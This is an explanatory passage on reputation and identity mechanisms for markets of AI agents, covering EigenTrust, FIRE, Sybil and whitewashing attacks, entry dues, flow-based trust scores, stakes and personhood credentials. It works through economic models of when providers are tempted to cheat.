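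| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Final | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

B scores higher than the pre-trusted agent because both of the other agents rate it well. Kamvar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where pre-trusted members had above-average scores but rarely the highest.

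Although the system was built to work without a central authority, its scores still depend heavily on who chooses the pre-trusted members and whom they choose. If the designers had chosen C instead of A, C's final score would rise from 0.22 to 0.40 and A's would fall from 0.36 to 0.17, even though nobody's experience had changed. The reserved trust is meant to stop closed groups from keeping a high score. If B and C praised only each other and A had dealt with neither, they would lose a fifth of their combined score in every round, whereas at *a* = 0 they would keep all of it. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers, and warn against including anyone who belongs to a malicious group.

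In one simulation, 40% of members always served bad files and vouched for one another, and even honest members served a bad file 5% of the time. About 87% of downloads were bad when users picked sources at random, compared with about 10% with EigenTrust.

The client in the example could use these scores to rank providers but not to apply its threshold. The scores always add up to 1 and would be the same if all three agents were mediocre, so B's 0.41 does not mean a 41% chance of a sound report. The calculation also gives a zero both to a member that *i* has never met and to one that has let it down. And it assumes that agents that do good work also give honest opinions, but a skilled bug-finder could easily be a careless judge of others or have a reason to recommend its friends.

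### FIRE and its four sources

EigenTrust gives each agent one score that everyone shares. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) argues that agents with different owners won't want to depend on a single reputation service, so each should judge for itself. Its model, FIRE, combines four sources of information: the client's own dealings with the provider, rules about roles, reports from witnesses, and references that the provider presents.

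Under a role rule, the client might expect honesty from any agent with the same owner, or slightly less than the promised quality from an ordinary seller. To find witnesses, the client asks agents it knows, which either share their ratings or refer it to others that may know more. To build up references, like those in a job application, the provider asks each client for a signed rating and shows the best ones to new clients.

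Each source *K* yields a rating *T*ₖ from −1 to +1 and a reliability ρₖ from 0 to 1. The reliability rises with the number of recent ratings and falls if they disagree. The client also chooses an importance *W*ₖ for each source, and the overall rating is

*T* = Σ *W*ₖρₖ*T*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖρₖ.

The table applies this to the unknown bug-finder, using the default importance values from Huynh and colleagues and invented ratings.

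| Source | Rating | Reliability | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dealings | None yet | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Role rules | −0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Witnesses | +0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| References | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The overall rating is +0.49. If the client then hires the provider a few times and gives it ratings that average +0.2, with a reliability of 0.5, the overall rating drops to +0.38. The client's own experience then has more weight than any other source.

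References carry the least weight because the provider selects them. A provider that fails half the time could do 100 jobs and show ten flawless references, and a client that put only those ten into the Beta formula would estimate its success rate at 92%. References are still useful because they are available immediately. Huynh and colleagues simulated a market with 100 providers, about half of them harmful, and measured the benefit of each deal on a scale from −10 to 10. By their tenth deal, clients that relied on their own experience and witnesses gained 2.6 on average, and clients that also used references gained 5.9.

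The simulation assumed that all witnesses and referees were honest, which Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system. The results therefore show how much honest references can help, but provide little evidence of how well references would work in a market where agents can invent them.

FIRE also did better than SPORAS, an earlier system that pools everyone's ratings. After ten rounds, FIRE used an average of 3.3 ratings per assessment and SPORAS used 15.6, yet FIRE's users gained about 2 points more per deal. Service quality in the simulation depended on the distance between client and provider. Other clients' ratings were therefore often a poor guide, and FIRE gave more weight to the client's own ratings.

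### Newcomers without a record

A new provider scores 1/2 under the Beta formula and usually zero under EigenTrust. If clients always choose the provider with the highest score, the newcomer never gets the job that would start its record. Kamvar and colleagues simulated this policy with 20 honest members. In each run, one member's lead kept growing until it was on course to supply nearly every file it could. A different member led each time, so early luck seems to have mattered more than quality. To fix this, they chose sources with probabilities proportional to their scores and gave members with a score of zero a 10% chance of selection.

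Low prices don't always win a newcomer its first customers. The cautious client gains $100 from a sound report and loses $250 from an unsound one. At even odds it expects to lose $75, so it should turn down a newcomer that offers to work for free. The less exposed client, which risks only the price, would accept any discount. If the newcomer completes six jobs for such clients without a failure, it scores 7/8, or 87.5%, and the cautious client should be willing to hire it.

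Chishti and colleagues list other ways for a newcomer to start: a larger stake, a restricted environment for its first jobs, or demonstration tasks. A bug-finder could demonstrate its ability on planted bugs, as in the test described earlier. Nobody has established the right balance between protecting clients and admitting newcomers. Making entry easier for honest newcomers also makes it easier for an agent that has just dropped a bad record, which the next section covers.

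### Separate scores for separate skills

A good record in one kind of work may be weak evidence of ability in another. In the audit of resellers, for instance, two models had nearly equal scores on science questions but very different scores on competition mathematics.

AgentReputation, the design by Chishti and colleagues, therefore gives an agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each entry in the underlying record lists the task, the kind and strength of the check, the result, the date, and any later disputes or reversals. When a client needs a security audit, the system uses only the security card and gives more weight to recent results and to those that passed stronger checks.

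Chishti and colleagues compare two agents bidding to audit a financial program that holds $10 million. The first has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, plus ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. The second has done 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85% of the audits. A single score for all work would favour the first agent, but they argue that the client should choose the second.

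Separating the cards isn't enough to produce that answer. Suppose the first agent passed all ten scanner checks. Its security card then scores 11/12, or 92%, under the Beta formula, compared with 83% for the second agent. The second agent wins only if scanner checks count for much less than expert reviews. The first agent still leads with 86% if a scanner check counts half as much as an expert review, but it drops to 78% and loses if a check counts a quarter as much. Chishti and colleagues haven't set these weights, so their design doesn't yet determine which agent to choose in their own example.

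Narrow cards also contain little evidence. A provider with 30 flawless jobs spread evenly over ten kinds of work scores 97% overall but only 80% on each card, which isn't enough for the cautious client. Sharing evidence between similar tasks would help, if somebody can measure how similar they are.

Chishti and colleagues did not test any of this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated a related design with five types of work. The simulated attackers built a good record in writing code and then delivered bad work in security review. The attack succeeded 22% of the time when clients chose providers at random and 38% of the time when they used one EigenTrust score for all work. When clients used a separate score for each type of work, the attack succeeded 22% of the time, so separate scores were no better than choosing at random.

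The full design also shared evidence between topics and took away the stakes of agents caught cheating. It cut the success rate to 3%, compared with 33% without the penalties. Most of the effect therefore came from the penalties, which had a false-positive rate of 55%. The simulation tested deliberate cheating, but not whether an honest agent's skill in one task predicts its skill in another. That would be fairly easy to study by giving the same agents many kinds of work and comparing the results.

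### Records built on easy jobs

Even within one kind of work, an agent can raise its score by choosing easy jobs. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a tamper-proof record doesn't prevent this, because every entry is true. The table shows two hypothetical bug-finding agents with 100 jobs each.

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider X | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 |
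| Provider Y | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 |

Agent Y is better than agent X at both easy and hard jobs, but X has a much higher overall score. A longer record would only make clients more confident in the wrong ranking.

A fairer score compares each provider with how an average one would have done on the same jobs. If average providers succeed on 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, they would have succeeded on 85 of X's jobs and 50 of Y's. X had 1 fewer success than that, and Y had 9 more. Somebody has to classify each job's difficulty before the outcome is known, and it is often hard to predict how difficult a program's bugs will be to find. Weighting jobs by price is simpler, but a large, routine job can cost more than a small, difficult one.

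Penalizing agents for refusing hard jobs would be a mistake, because clients want providers to decline work they can't do. X's refusals become a problem only when a client with a hard job uses X's overall score to predict how well X will do that job.

### Where the records are kept

The client also has to know that the record it sees is complete. The three main places to keep records differ in who can hide a bad result.

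| | Platform | Public ledger | Signed credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | The operator | Many computers, each with a copy | The agent |
| Who can hide a bad result | The operator | Nobody, once it is on the ledger | The agent |
| Who can read it | Anyone the operator allows | Everyone | Anyone the agent shows it to |
| If the agent changes marketplace | The record usually stays behind | The record remains readable | The agent takes it along |

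A platform that also handles payments can check that a rater really was a customer. But clients have to trust the operator, who may prefer to hide a popular provider's failures. Chishti and colleagues note that signing an entry shows it is authentic but doesn't stop the operator from deleting others. A provider that leaves also risks losing years of good ratings, which gives the operator power over it.

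A public ledger prevents records from being deleted. Storing full bug reports on it would be expensive and would expose clients' secrets, so Chishti and colleagues store the evidence elsewhere and put only hashes on the ledger. If the evidence later disappears, nobody can recover its contents from the hash. Permanent public entries also create the freelancer's privacy problem described in the section on identity.

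Signed credentials protect privacy better. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a provider holding a portfolio of them, each covering a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. The provider can show a client the relevant credentials and keep the rest private but, as with FIRE's references, it can also leave out every failure.

Combining a ledger with credentials could reveal when a provider leaves out some of its results. Suppose the ledger lists every job the provider accepted, without details, and the provider holds the signed results. If the provider shows a client 40 good results and the ledger lists 50 jobs, the client knows to ask about the other ten. An escrow contract of the kind ERC-8183 describes could produce the list automatically, since each job begins with a public payment. The list would still miss jobs that clients paid for in other ways, and an operator with enough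 identifiers could have commissioned all 40 good jobs itself.

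## What happens when new identities cost almost nothing?

Suppose the provider's operator registers 40 client identifiers and uses each one to pay the provider $50 and leave it a good rating. The payments come back to the operator, so it spends only the fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for settling an x402 payment at 1.7 cents, so the 40 ratings cost 68 cents. The Beta formula then gives the provider a score of 41/42, or 98%.

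In a Sybil attack, one party holds many identifiers at the same time. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found widespread Sybil manipulation in ERC-8004's reputation records. Whitewashing needs only one identifier at a time. For example, an agent with 5 good outcomes and 15 bad ones scores 27%, and its operator can raise that to 50% by deleting the agent and registering it again.

Whitewashing and ratings from invented clients need different defences. Giving newcomers a low score takes away the reward for whitewashing, but 40 invented clients can still raise a newcomer's score. Ignoring ratings from unknown clients prevents this, but doesn't reveal that a newcomer used to trade under another name.

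### Telling 40 parties from one

The client is trying to determine how many parties control the 40 identifiers. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that in a large network this is practically impossible unless a central authority vouches for the identifiers. The argument holds even if every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature, because anyone can generate as many key pairs as they like and the client sees only the messages signed with those keys.

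Without an authority, a client can directly confirm that two identifiers belong to different parties only by asking them to do something that one party could not do alone. For example, it could send each identifier a random number *y* and ask for two numbers *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* ends in *n* zero bits. Finding them takes trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes a single hash. If 40 identifiers answer within a minute, one or more parties have supplied 40 machines' worth of computing.

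One operator can still pass a computational puzzle test under many identifiers. The client has to make the puzzle easy enough for the weakest honest provider, so an operator with ρ times that provider's computing power can present ρ identifiers. For example, if a freelancer's laptop has to pass, an operator who rents a thousand times its power for a minute can pass as a thousand freelancers. The client also has to test all identifiers at once, which is hard in an open market where agents arrive all day. Otherwise, a single machine can solve the puzzles one after another. Storage tests can run for longer, because the client can keep asking for excerpts from a large file that each identifier must hold, but they tie up most of the disk space an honest provider needs for its work.

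Established members could instead vouch for newcomers. If each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding members can admit as many fakes as they like, and so can one operator with enough computing power to pass as ten members. Even an operator with one weak machine can get multiple identifiers accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, it can present a different identifier to each group of ten and get all 100 accepted.

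Douceur observed that many systems implicitly rely on a central authority, because some organisation hands out the network addresses, domain names or hardware keys they use to tell machines apart. The domain names and attested chips described earlier limit copies this way, since an operator has to buy each one. A market without an authority cannot tell how many distinct parties it has, but it can make each identifier cost something. This defence works only if that cost exceeds what an operator gains from one more identifier.

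### What free renaming costs everyone

Whitewashing does damage even if every record is public and accurate. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much damage in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, *M* players meet in random pairs each period, and each one cooperates or cheats. In the bug hunt, cooperating might mean careful work by the provider and prompt payment by the client. The first number in each cell is the payoff to "you", and the second is the other player's.

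| | Other player cooperates | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| You cheat | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

After each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new players arrives, so players stay for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see what each identifier has done and how its past partners behaved. With a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what it intended, and with the same probability it loses its identifier and must start again as a newcomer.

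If players cannot change their identifiers, a simple rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and cheats anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period if it is still there, which has probability 1 − α. If we ignore mistakes, players do at least as well by following the rule when 2(1 − α) is at least 1, so α can be at most one half. Everyone then cooperates, and the average payoff per period is 1.

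Free renaming destroys this arrangement. A player can cheat, take a new identifier and be welcomed as a newcomer, earning 2 in every period.

Collective punishment would remove the incentive to rename. If all players agree to cheat forever once anyone has cheated, a cheater can't avoid punishment by taking a new name. But a single mistake then ends all cooperation, and with 10,000 players and one mistake per 1,000 decisions, about ten mistakes happen in every period. Limiting the punishment to a few periods doesn't help in a large population, because new mistakes keep restarting it before it ends.

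### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick propose making a new identifier less valuable than an old one. Newcomers always cooperate. Veterans with a clean record cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers. The newcomers' loss works like an entry fee that goes to the veterans. In each period, the veterans all use the same public random number to decide whether to cheat newcomers.

How often they have to do so follows from comparing the gain from cheating with the loss from starting again. Call the frequency *q*. A veteran that cheats when it should cooperate gains 1. It is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, and returns as a newcomer. If it then meets a veteran in a period when dues apply, it loses 2, because it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because it misses its own chance to collect dues. When mistakes are rare and players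 are many, cheating stops paying when

(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, which gives *q* = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Each act of cheating lowers the two players' combined payoff by 1. A random player is a veteran with probability 1 − α, meets a newcomer with probability α, and takes dues with probability *q*. Multiplying these gives α/(2 − α), so the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share of players replaced each period | How often veterans cheat newcomers | Average payoff |
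|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.947 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.889 |

At α = 0.1, the community loses only about 5% of what it would earn with fixed identifiers. Newcomers bear the whole loss. Their expected payoff in their first period is about −0.05, while veterans average 1.06.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 0.3, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better than taking dues from newcomers when the population is large and mistakes are rare. Any stable arrangement has to keep veterans far enough ahead of newcomers that nobody wants to start again. At α = 0.1, a cheat has a 90% chance of suffering this gap, so it must be at least 1.11 to offset the gain of 1 from cheating once (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). Taking dues is the least wasteful way to create the gap, because the newcomer loses 2 but the veteran gains an extra 1.

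A more selective rule would penalize newcomers only if somebody cheated in the previous period. In a small group that made no mistakes, newcomers would never be penalized, because a veteran that cheated and returned under a new name would face the penalty it had triggered. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be penalized. Scaling the penalty to the amount of cheating doesn't help, because one more cheat among thousands hardly changes the total.

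Real communities have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of *Magic* cards who expected the party without a reputation to send its card first. A new bug-finder might have to deliver its report before the client pays anything. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient in the model, because it holds back trade without benefiting veterans. But all players in the model are equally able, whereas real clients also use small jobs to test a provider's ability.

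Dues may work badly for software agents that keep a name for only a few deals. Once α exceeds about 0.38, a cheat loses less in dues than it gained by cheating, even if dues are taken from every newcomer. Of the 136,646 x402 buyers that Ramji and colleagues identified over 90 days, fewer than 3% paid anyone in the following 30 days. This suggests that many identifiers are short-lived, though it doesn't show how many deals each buyer made before stopping.

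The model also rules out Sybil attacks by giving each player one identifier at a time and pairing players at random. In a market where agents choose their partners, an operator could have its veterans collect the dues from its own newcomers and so keep the money.

Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005) models a population in which successful strategies spread. Some members help anyone with a good record and help strangers with probability *p*. Others, called whitewashers, never help anyone and change their names continually. The helpful members can win only if *p* is below one half, and even then they do not always win. Veterans in Friedman and Resnick's model likewise have to cheat newcomers more than half the time, whatever the value of α.

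### Copying the whole network

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of formulas for computing reputation from ratings cannot prevent attacks like the one with 40 invented clients. These formulas are symmetric, which means they treat all participants alike, so swapping two agents' names swaps their scores. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric in its basic form. Under any symmetric formula, an agent can improve its rank by adding fake participants, unless the formula gives everyone the same score.

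The proof works by copying existing agents and their ratings. Suppose agents A and B both rate a provider T highly, which puts T at the top of the ranking, and nobody has rated provider M. M's operator registers three new agents, A′, B′ and T′, and has A′ and B′ rate T′ exactly as A and B rated T. Because the two groups have identical ratings, a symmetric function must give T′ the same score as T, even though T′ was registered later. M's operator now controls an agent tied for first. The operator could in principle copy a network of a million agents in the same way.

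The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, under which no symmetric function can protect its ranking even against attackers limited to one extra identifier.

The theorem applies when an operator can forge ratings as easily as names. It doesn't apply if a rating counts only when money has gone to somebody outside the operator's control, because the operator must then pay for each link in the copy. It also doesn't cover functions that favour particular participants.

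### Scores that start from someone the client trusts

In the copied-network example, the client may know that it has dealt with A and has never heard of A′. If the client computes scores by following trust outward from A, it reaches T but never T′, because nobody in the real network has rated anyone in the copy. Adding a million more agents to the copy would not create a path from A to the copy.

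Maximum flow turns this idea into a score. Each rating acts as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most water that can flow to it from the client. If the client gives A 10 units of trust and A gives M 3, M scores 3. M can create 1,000 fakes that all trust it completely, but any water reaching them must first pass through the pipe from A to M, so neither M nor its fakes can score above 3.

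M may still be able to outrank a rival. If some of the trust that reaches the rival flows through M, M can lower the rival's score by withdrawing its own rating. Loiseau's slides therefore classify maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks. PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting point, protects both. An agent cannot lengthen the shortest chain to a rival that is closer to the start, because that chain doesn't pass through the agent.

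EigenTrust also has a chosen starting point, its pre-trusted members, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. That alone doesn't make it immune to fake identities. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for reputation systems where members work for one another.

With this method, different clients see different scores for the same provider, and a client with no links to other agents has no starting point. The method also works only if honest agents are hard to fool. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out that defences based on networks of trust assume that fake identities can obtain few links to honest members, and that this assumption fails at the edges of a network. An operator can also buy an established identifier along with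 all its links.

### Using payments instead of ratings

Ramji and colleagues, who worked at the stablecoin company Circle, applied the flow idea to x402, using data on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million made between March and August 2026. When a client has paid for a testing tool, their system, Anduin, passes trust from the client to the tool, from the tool to its other buyers, and from those buyers to the bug-finders they have paid. Each link can carry up to the amount the buyer paid.

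An attacker can create fake buyers to pay its own bug-finder and keep the money. But those buyers count only if they also pay for the testing tool, and that money goes to the tool's honest owner. Ramji and colleagues proved that however many identities an attacker creates, its bug-finder's score cannot exceed what the attacker has spent with providers the client already uses.

Suppose the client paid $4 for the tool. One other buyer paid $8 for the tool and $8 to a bug-finder, and another paid $1 to each. Under plain maximum flow, the bug-finder scores 4, because all the flow must pass through the client's $4 link. This cap produced ties for first place for 78% of the buyers tested. A second version multiplies the capacity of the client's link by the number of buyers who use both services. Here there are two, so the link can carry 8 and the bug-finder scores 8.

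The team tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider they had not used before. In 22.8% of cases, the second version put the buyer's chosen provider first in a list that averaged 381 candidates. A simple count of shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%, but was much easier to manipulate. An attacker could reach the top of all 813 lists for $358 under the simple count. Under the flow rating, this would take $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent in total.

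Reaching the top 25 on every list still costs only $554 under the flow rating. An attacker could reach the top of the largest buyer's list for $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. An attacker hoping to see a valuable program's source code would pay that. It would also receive real services, so the attack would cost even less if it could use or resell them.

Anduin also measures what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well, because a buyer that regrets its purchase leaves the same payment on the ledger as a satisfied one. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that does good work for some clients in order to cheat others. A client that has never paid anyone gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such clients start from a list of approved providers, but this brings back the central authority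 that open markets are meant to avoid.

### Entry fees and stakes

The most direct remedy is to charge for each identifier. Suppose clients trust every newcomer once and refuse anyone who has cheated. The bug-finder gains $34 each time it skims a program, but then needs a new identifier for its next job. If there is a 90% chance of another job, Feldman and Chuang's analysis implies that the fee must exceed $34/0.9, or about $38. An honest provider that earns $15 per job would need three jobs to recover that fee.

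With a fee of this kind, veterans no longer have to mistreat newcomers. If the market shares the fees among its members, they lose nothing on average. But members who expect to leave soon won't get their money back, and others may stay only to collect their share.

Friedman and Resnick's main objection is that one fee cannot suit both rich and poor. In their example with α = 0.1, a dollar is worth 1 unit of payoff to a poor player and 0.01 to a wealthy one. Cheating once gains 1 unit, and a cheat has a 90% chance of still being around to pay the fee again. A fee of $1.11 is enough to deter the poor player, but deterring the wealthy one takes $111. The poor player would not pay that much to join, because it can expect to earn only 10 units from the game. A fee low enough for the poor player to join would let the wealthy one cheat as often as it liked. In an agent market, a freelancer with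 one bug-finding agent would pay the same fee as a company for which $111 is negligible.

The fee that stops whitewashing may also be the wrong size for stopping Sybil attacks. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) considers a reward of 10 that the participants share equally. Suppose you face three others and each identity costs 0.1. With one identity you receive 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and with two you receive 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. Your profit is highest with 14 identities, at about 6.8. The fee has to reach 1.5 to make a second identity unprofitable, which is 60% of an honest participant's share.

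The same problem affects attempts to help newcomers. EigenTrust reserves a 10% chance of selection for members without a score. If ten honest newcomers share that chance and an operator registers 90 more identities, the operator gets nine-tenths of the jobs meant for newcomers. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* that only one method of allocating a single good always allocates it, treats everyone alike, never charges people who place no value on it, and gives nobody a reason to lie or add identities. That method is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a lottery cannot meet all these conditions.

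Stakes burden honest agents less than fees do because honest agents get their money back. A $38 stake costs an honest provider only the use of that money for a while. But stakes, unlike fees, require somebody to decide when an agent has behaved badly enough to lose its money. A market can also make an agent's influence proportional to its stake. An operator then gains nothing by splitting $1,000 among 40 identifiers, although the richest operator has the most influence.

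### One pseudonym per person

Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an issuer give each person exactly one pseudonym per market, free of charge. They call this a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. People may still use ordinary identifiers, but others will assume that anyone who does wants to be able to abandon theirs. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this restores full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they establish a reputation.

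To check that nobody gets two pseudonyms, the issuer has to know who is asking. A blind signature lets it check this without learning which pseudonym the person receives:

1. The person generates a new key pair and multiplies the public key by a secret random factor, which hides it.
2. The person signs the request with a key linked to their real identity.
3. The issuer checks that this person has not already had a pseudonym for this market, and signs the hidden key.
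4. The person removes the random factor, which leaves the issuer's valid signature on the new public key.

An example with small numbers shows how this is possible, though real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. The person wants a signature on the key 5 and picks 2 as the random number. They compute 5 × 2³ = 40, divide by 33 and send the remainder, which is also 7. The issuer raises this 7 to the power of its secret 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The person divides 28 by 2 and gets the signature, 14. Anyone can confirm that the issuer signed the key, because 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer never saw the 5 or the 14.

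The issuer might still guess who is behind a pseudonym if it appears in the market a minute after somebody asked for one, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using it. The market must also have only one issuer, or its issuers must share their lists of applicants, so that people can't collect a pseudonym from each.

A system that allows only one fresh start is hard on people who lose it through no fault of their own. If a thief copies a private key, its owner needs a replacement, but the issuer cannot tell which pseudonym to cancel because the blind signature hid it. If the issuer gave out replacements on request, cheats could get them by falsely claiming theft.

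Personhood credentials apply the same idea more widely. They show that the holder is a real person who has not already received one, ideally without revealing who that person is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per human principal as a basic control. It compares this to the checks that websites already make with state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and notes that these are not easy to scale. Whoever makes the checks is the kind of authority that Douceur's argument calls for. Ramji and colleagues object that personhood credentials certify identity rather than quality of service.

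The credential doesn't need to meet this objection, because its purpose is to make other evidence about quality harder to fake. A more serious weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. If they rent for $20 each, the 40 invented clients would cost $800 instead of 68 cents. That would stop an operator that wants to win a few $50 jobs, but not one that is after a valuable program.

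### One person with a thousand agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes binding every agent to its principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. If 40 clients that praise a provider all have the same principal, the reputation system can disregard their praise. The principal can still run as many agents as it likes. A limit of one agent per person would make little sense, since a company may have good reason to run a thousand bug-finders at once.

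A large company whose agents have honestly bought 1,000 bug reports from a provider knows more about that provider than a client that has bought one. Counting the company's ratings 1,000 times can let them outweigh everyone else's, but counting them once loses most of its experience. A compromise is to give each principal's ratings a combined weight equal to the square root of their number, which is about 32 for this company. But an operator that obtains ten credentials can split the same 1,000 ratings into ten groups of 100, each with a weight of 10, for a total of 100. Any such limit works only as well as the check that prevents people from getting extra credentials.

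Limits per principal can also discourage whitewashing. If the operator deletes a failing bug-finder and starts another, the new agent's starting score can come from the principal's record instead of being set to 1/2. A principal whose earlier agents satisfied 27% of their clients would start its next one at about 27%. That score may be unfairly low if the new agent runs a much better model, but the principal can win clients back by offering a stake or a lower price.

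Clients still need a separate record for each agent, because one principal's bug-finder and translator may differ greatly in quality. Ramji and colleagues found this problem in payment data, where the ledger mixes the histories of agents that share a wallet. They suggest giving each agent its own key under the shared account. The market could then use the agent's key to judge skill and the principal's credential to count ratings.

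The law treats a company as a person, but one human can found many companies, so the price of a new identity becomes the fee for registering a company. Tracing companies back to their human owners would solve this problem for small firms, but it makes less sense for a company with 100,000 shareholders, none of whom runs its agents.

Linking a principal's agents also reveals information that the principal may want to keep private. Friedman and Resnick would limit this by issuing a different pseudonym for each "arena", and they ask how wide an arena should be. One of their examples is someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather use a different name for each. With a single arena for the whole internet, a cheat could never escape its record, but anyone could connect everything a person's agents do. With separate arenas for testing web software and testing phone apps,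 the freelancer's affairs would be more private, but a provider that had cheated its clients in the first could enter the second with a clean record.

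## When does a reputation deter an agent from cheating?

The provider earns $34 more by skimming the program than by working carefully. If clients find out and nobody hires it again, it loses its $15 profit on every later job. Honesty is then more profitable if the provider expects at least three later jobs. If clients notice only one skim in four, the minimum rises to ten.

The standard argument for reputation is that a good record brings in future income, which the provider would lose by cheating. But a good record also gives the provider more to steal, because clients will show their most valuable programs to a provider with a long record. A hidden bug in one of those programs might sell for $5,000. Even a provider that was certain to be caught would need to expect more than 333 further jobs at $15 each to earn more by staying honest than by selling that bug.

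### Steal now or keep earning

Gatta and colleagues combine both effects in one model. An agent's record has a level, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which measures how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*, the value of the business clients entrust to the agent each period. In the numerical examples, *v* is the square root of level times maturity, so excellent ratings attract little business if only a few clients gave them.

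In each period, the agent either works honestly and keeps a fee *f* on every dollar of business, or steals a share θ of that business. After a theft, it pays *R* to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor record. A dollar earned next period is worth β dollars to the agent today, where β is between 0 and 1. β is closer to 1 when clients arrive often, because the next payment comes sooner.

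The comparison is easiest to see if records change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays level. Honest work is then worth *fv* + β*fv* + β²*fv* and so on, which adds up to *fv*/(1 − β). If starting again is worth *W*, theft pays when

θ*v* − *R* + β*W* > *fv*/(1 − β).

Each extra dollar of business adds θ to the left side and *f*/(1 − β) to the right. A better record therefore makes theft more tempting if θ is larger than *f*/(1 − β), and less tempting if it is smaller.

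Gatta and colleagues assume by default a 6% fee, a 70% share that the agent can steal, a re-entry cost equal to 5% of the maximum business, and a new record that attracts 1% of that maximum. Suppose the maximum is $1,000 per period and β is 0.9. The table compares two providers.

| Level | Maturity | Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
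| 0.95 | 0.04 | $195 | $117 | $92 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | $900 | $540 | $585 |

The newcomer with excellent ratings earns more by staying honest, while the established provider earns more by stealing. Honesty and theft are equally profitable at about $446 of business per period, so with these numbers clients are safest with a provider whose record is only moderately good.

The result reverses for a more patient agent. At β = 0.95, honest work is worth $1,080 to the established provider and theft only $591. This simple version assumes that an agent that starts again never gets more than $10 of business per period. If it could return to $900 per period within about 15 periods, theft would pay even at β = 0.95. Reputation therefore deters theft best where records are slow to build, but those are also the conditions that are hardest for honest newcomers.

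An agent with a long record can sometimes cheat and keep its name, because one bad rating barely lowers its score. Under the Beta formula, a provider with 900 good jobs out of 1,000 scores 89.9%, and after robbing one client it still scores 89.8%. Gatta and colleagues compared a market that forces a cheat to start again with one where it keeps its name and takes a single bad rating. Theft was generally profitable for a wider range of records in the second market. To deter theft, a score has to fall much further after a theft than after an ordinary bad job, so somebody has to be able to tell the two apart.

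These results come from a model with invented numbers and no random variation in ratings. They show that a higher reputation can increase an agent's temptation to cheat, but not how often this happens in real markets.

### The price of a stake

A stake can change the comparison, as it did for providers that swap models. Gatta and colleagues set the stake at a share *k* of the business in hand, so an agent that steals gets only θ − *k* per dollar. If locking up a dollar for one period costs an honest agent *c*, it earns *f* − *ck* per dollar of business instead of *f*.

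Suppose the established provider in the table has to stake 10% of its business, or $90, and *c* is 3 cents. The stake lowers the value of theft from $585 to $495 and the value of honesty from $540 to $513, so the provider now does better by staying honest. The stake costs it 5% of its income. If *c* were 5 cents, the two options would be worth almost exactly the same and the market would have to require a larger stake. The cost of staking depends on what else the provider could do with the money. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes, or accepting assets that have few other uses.

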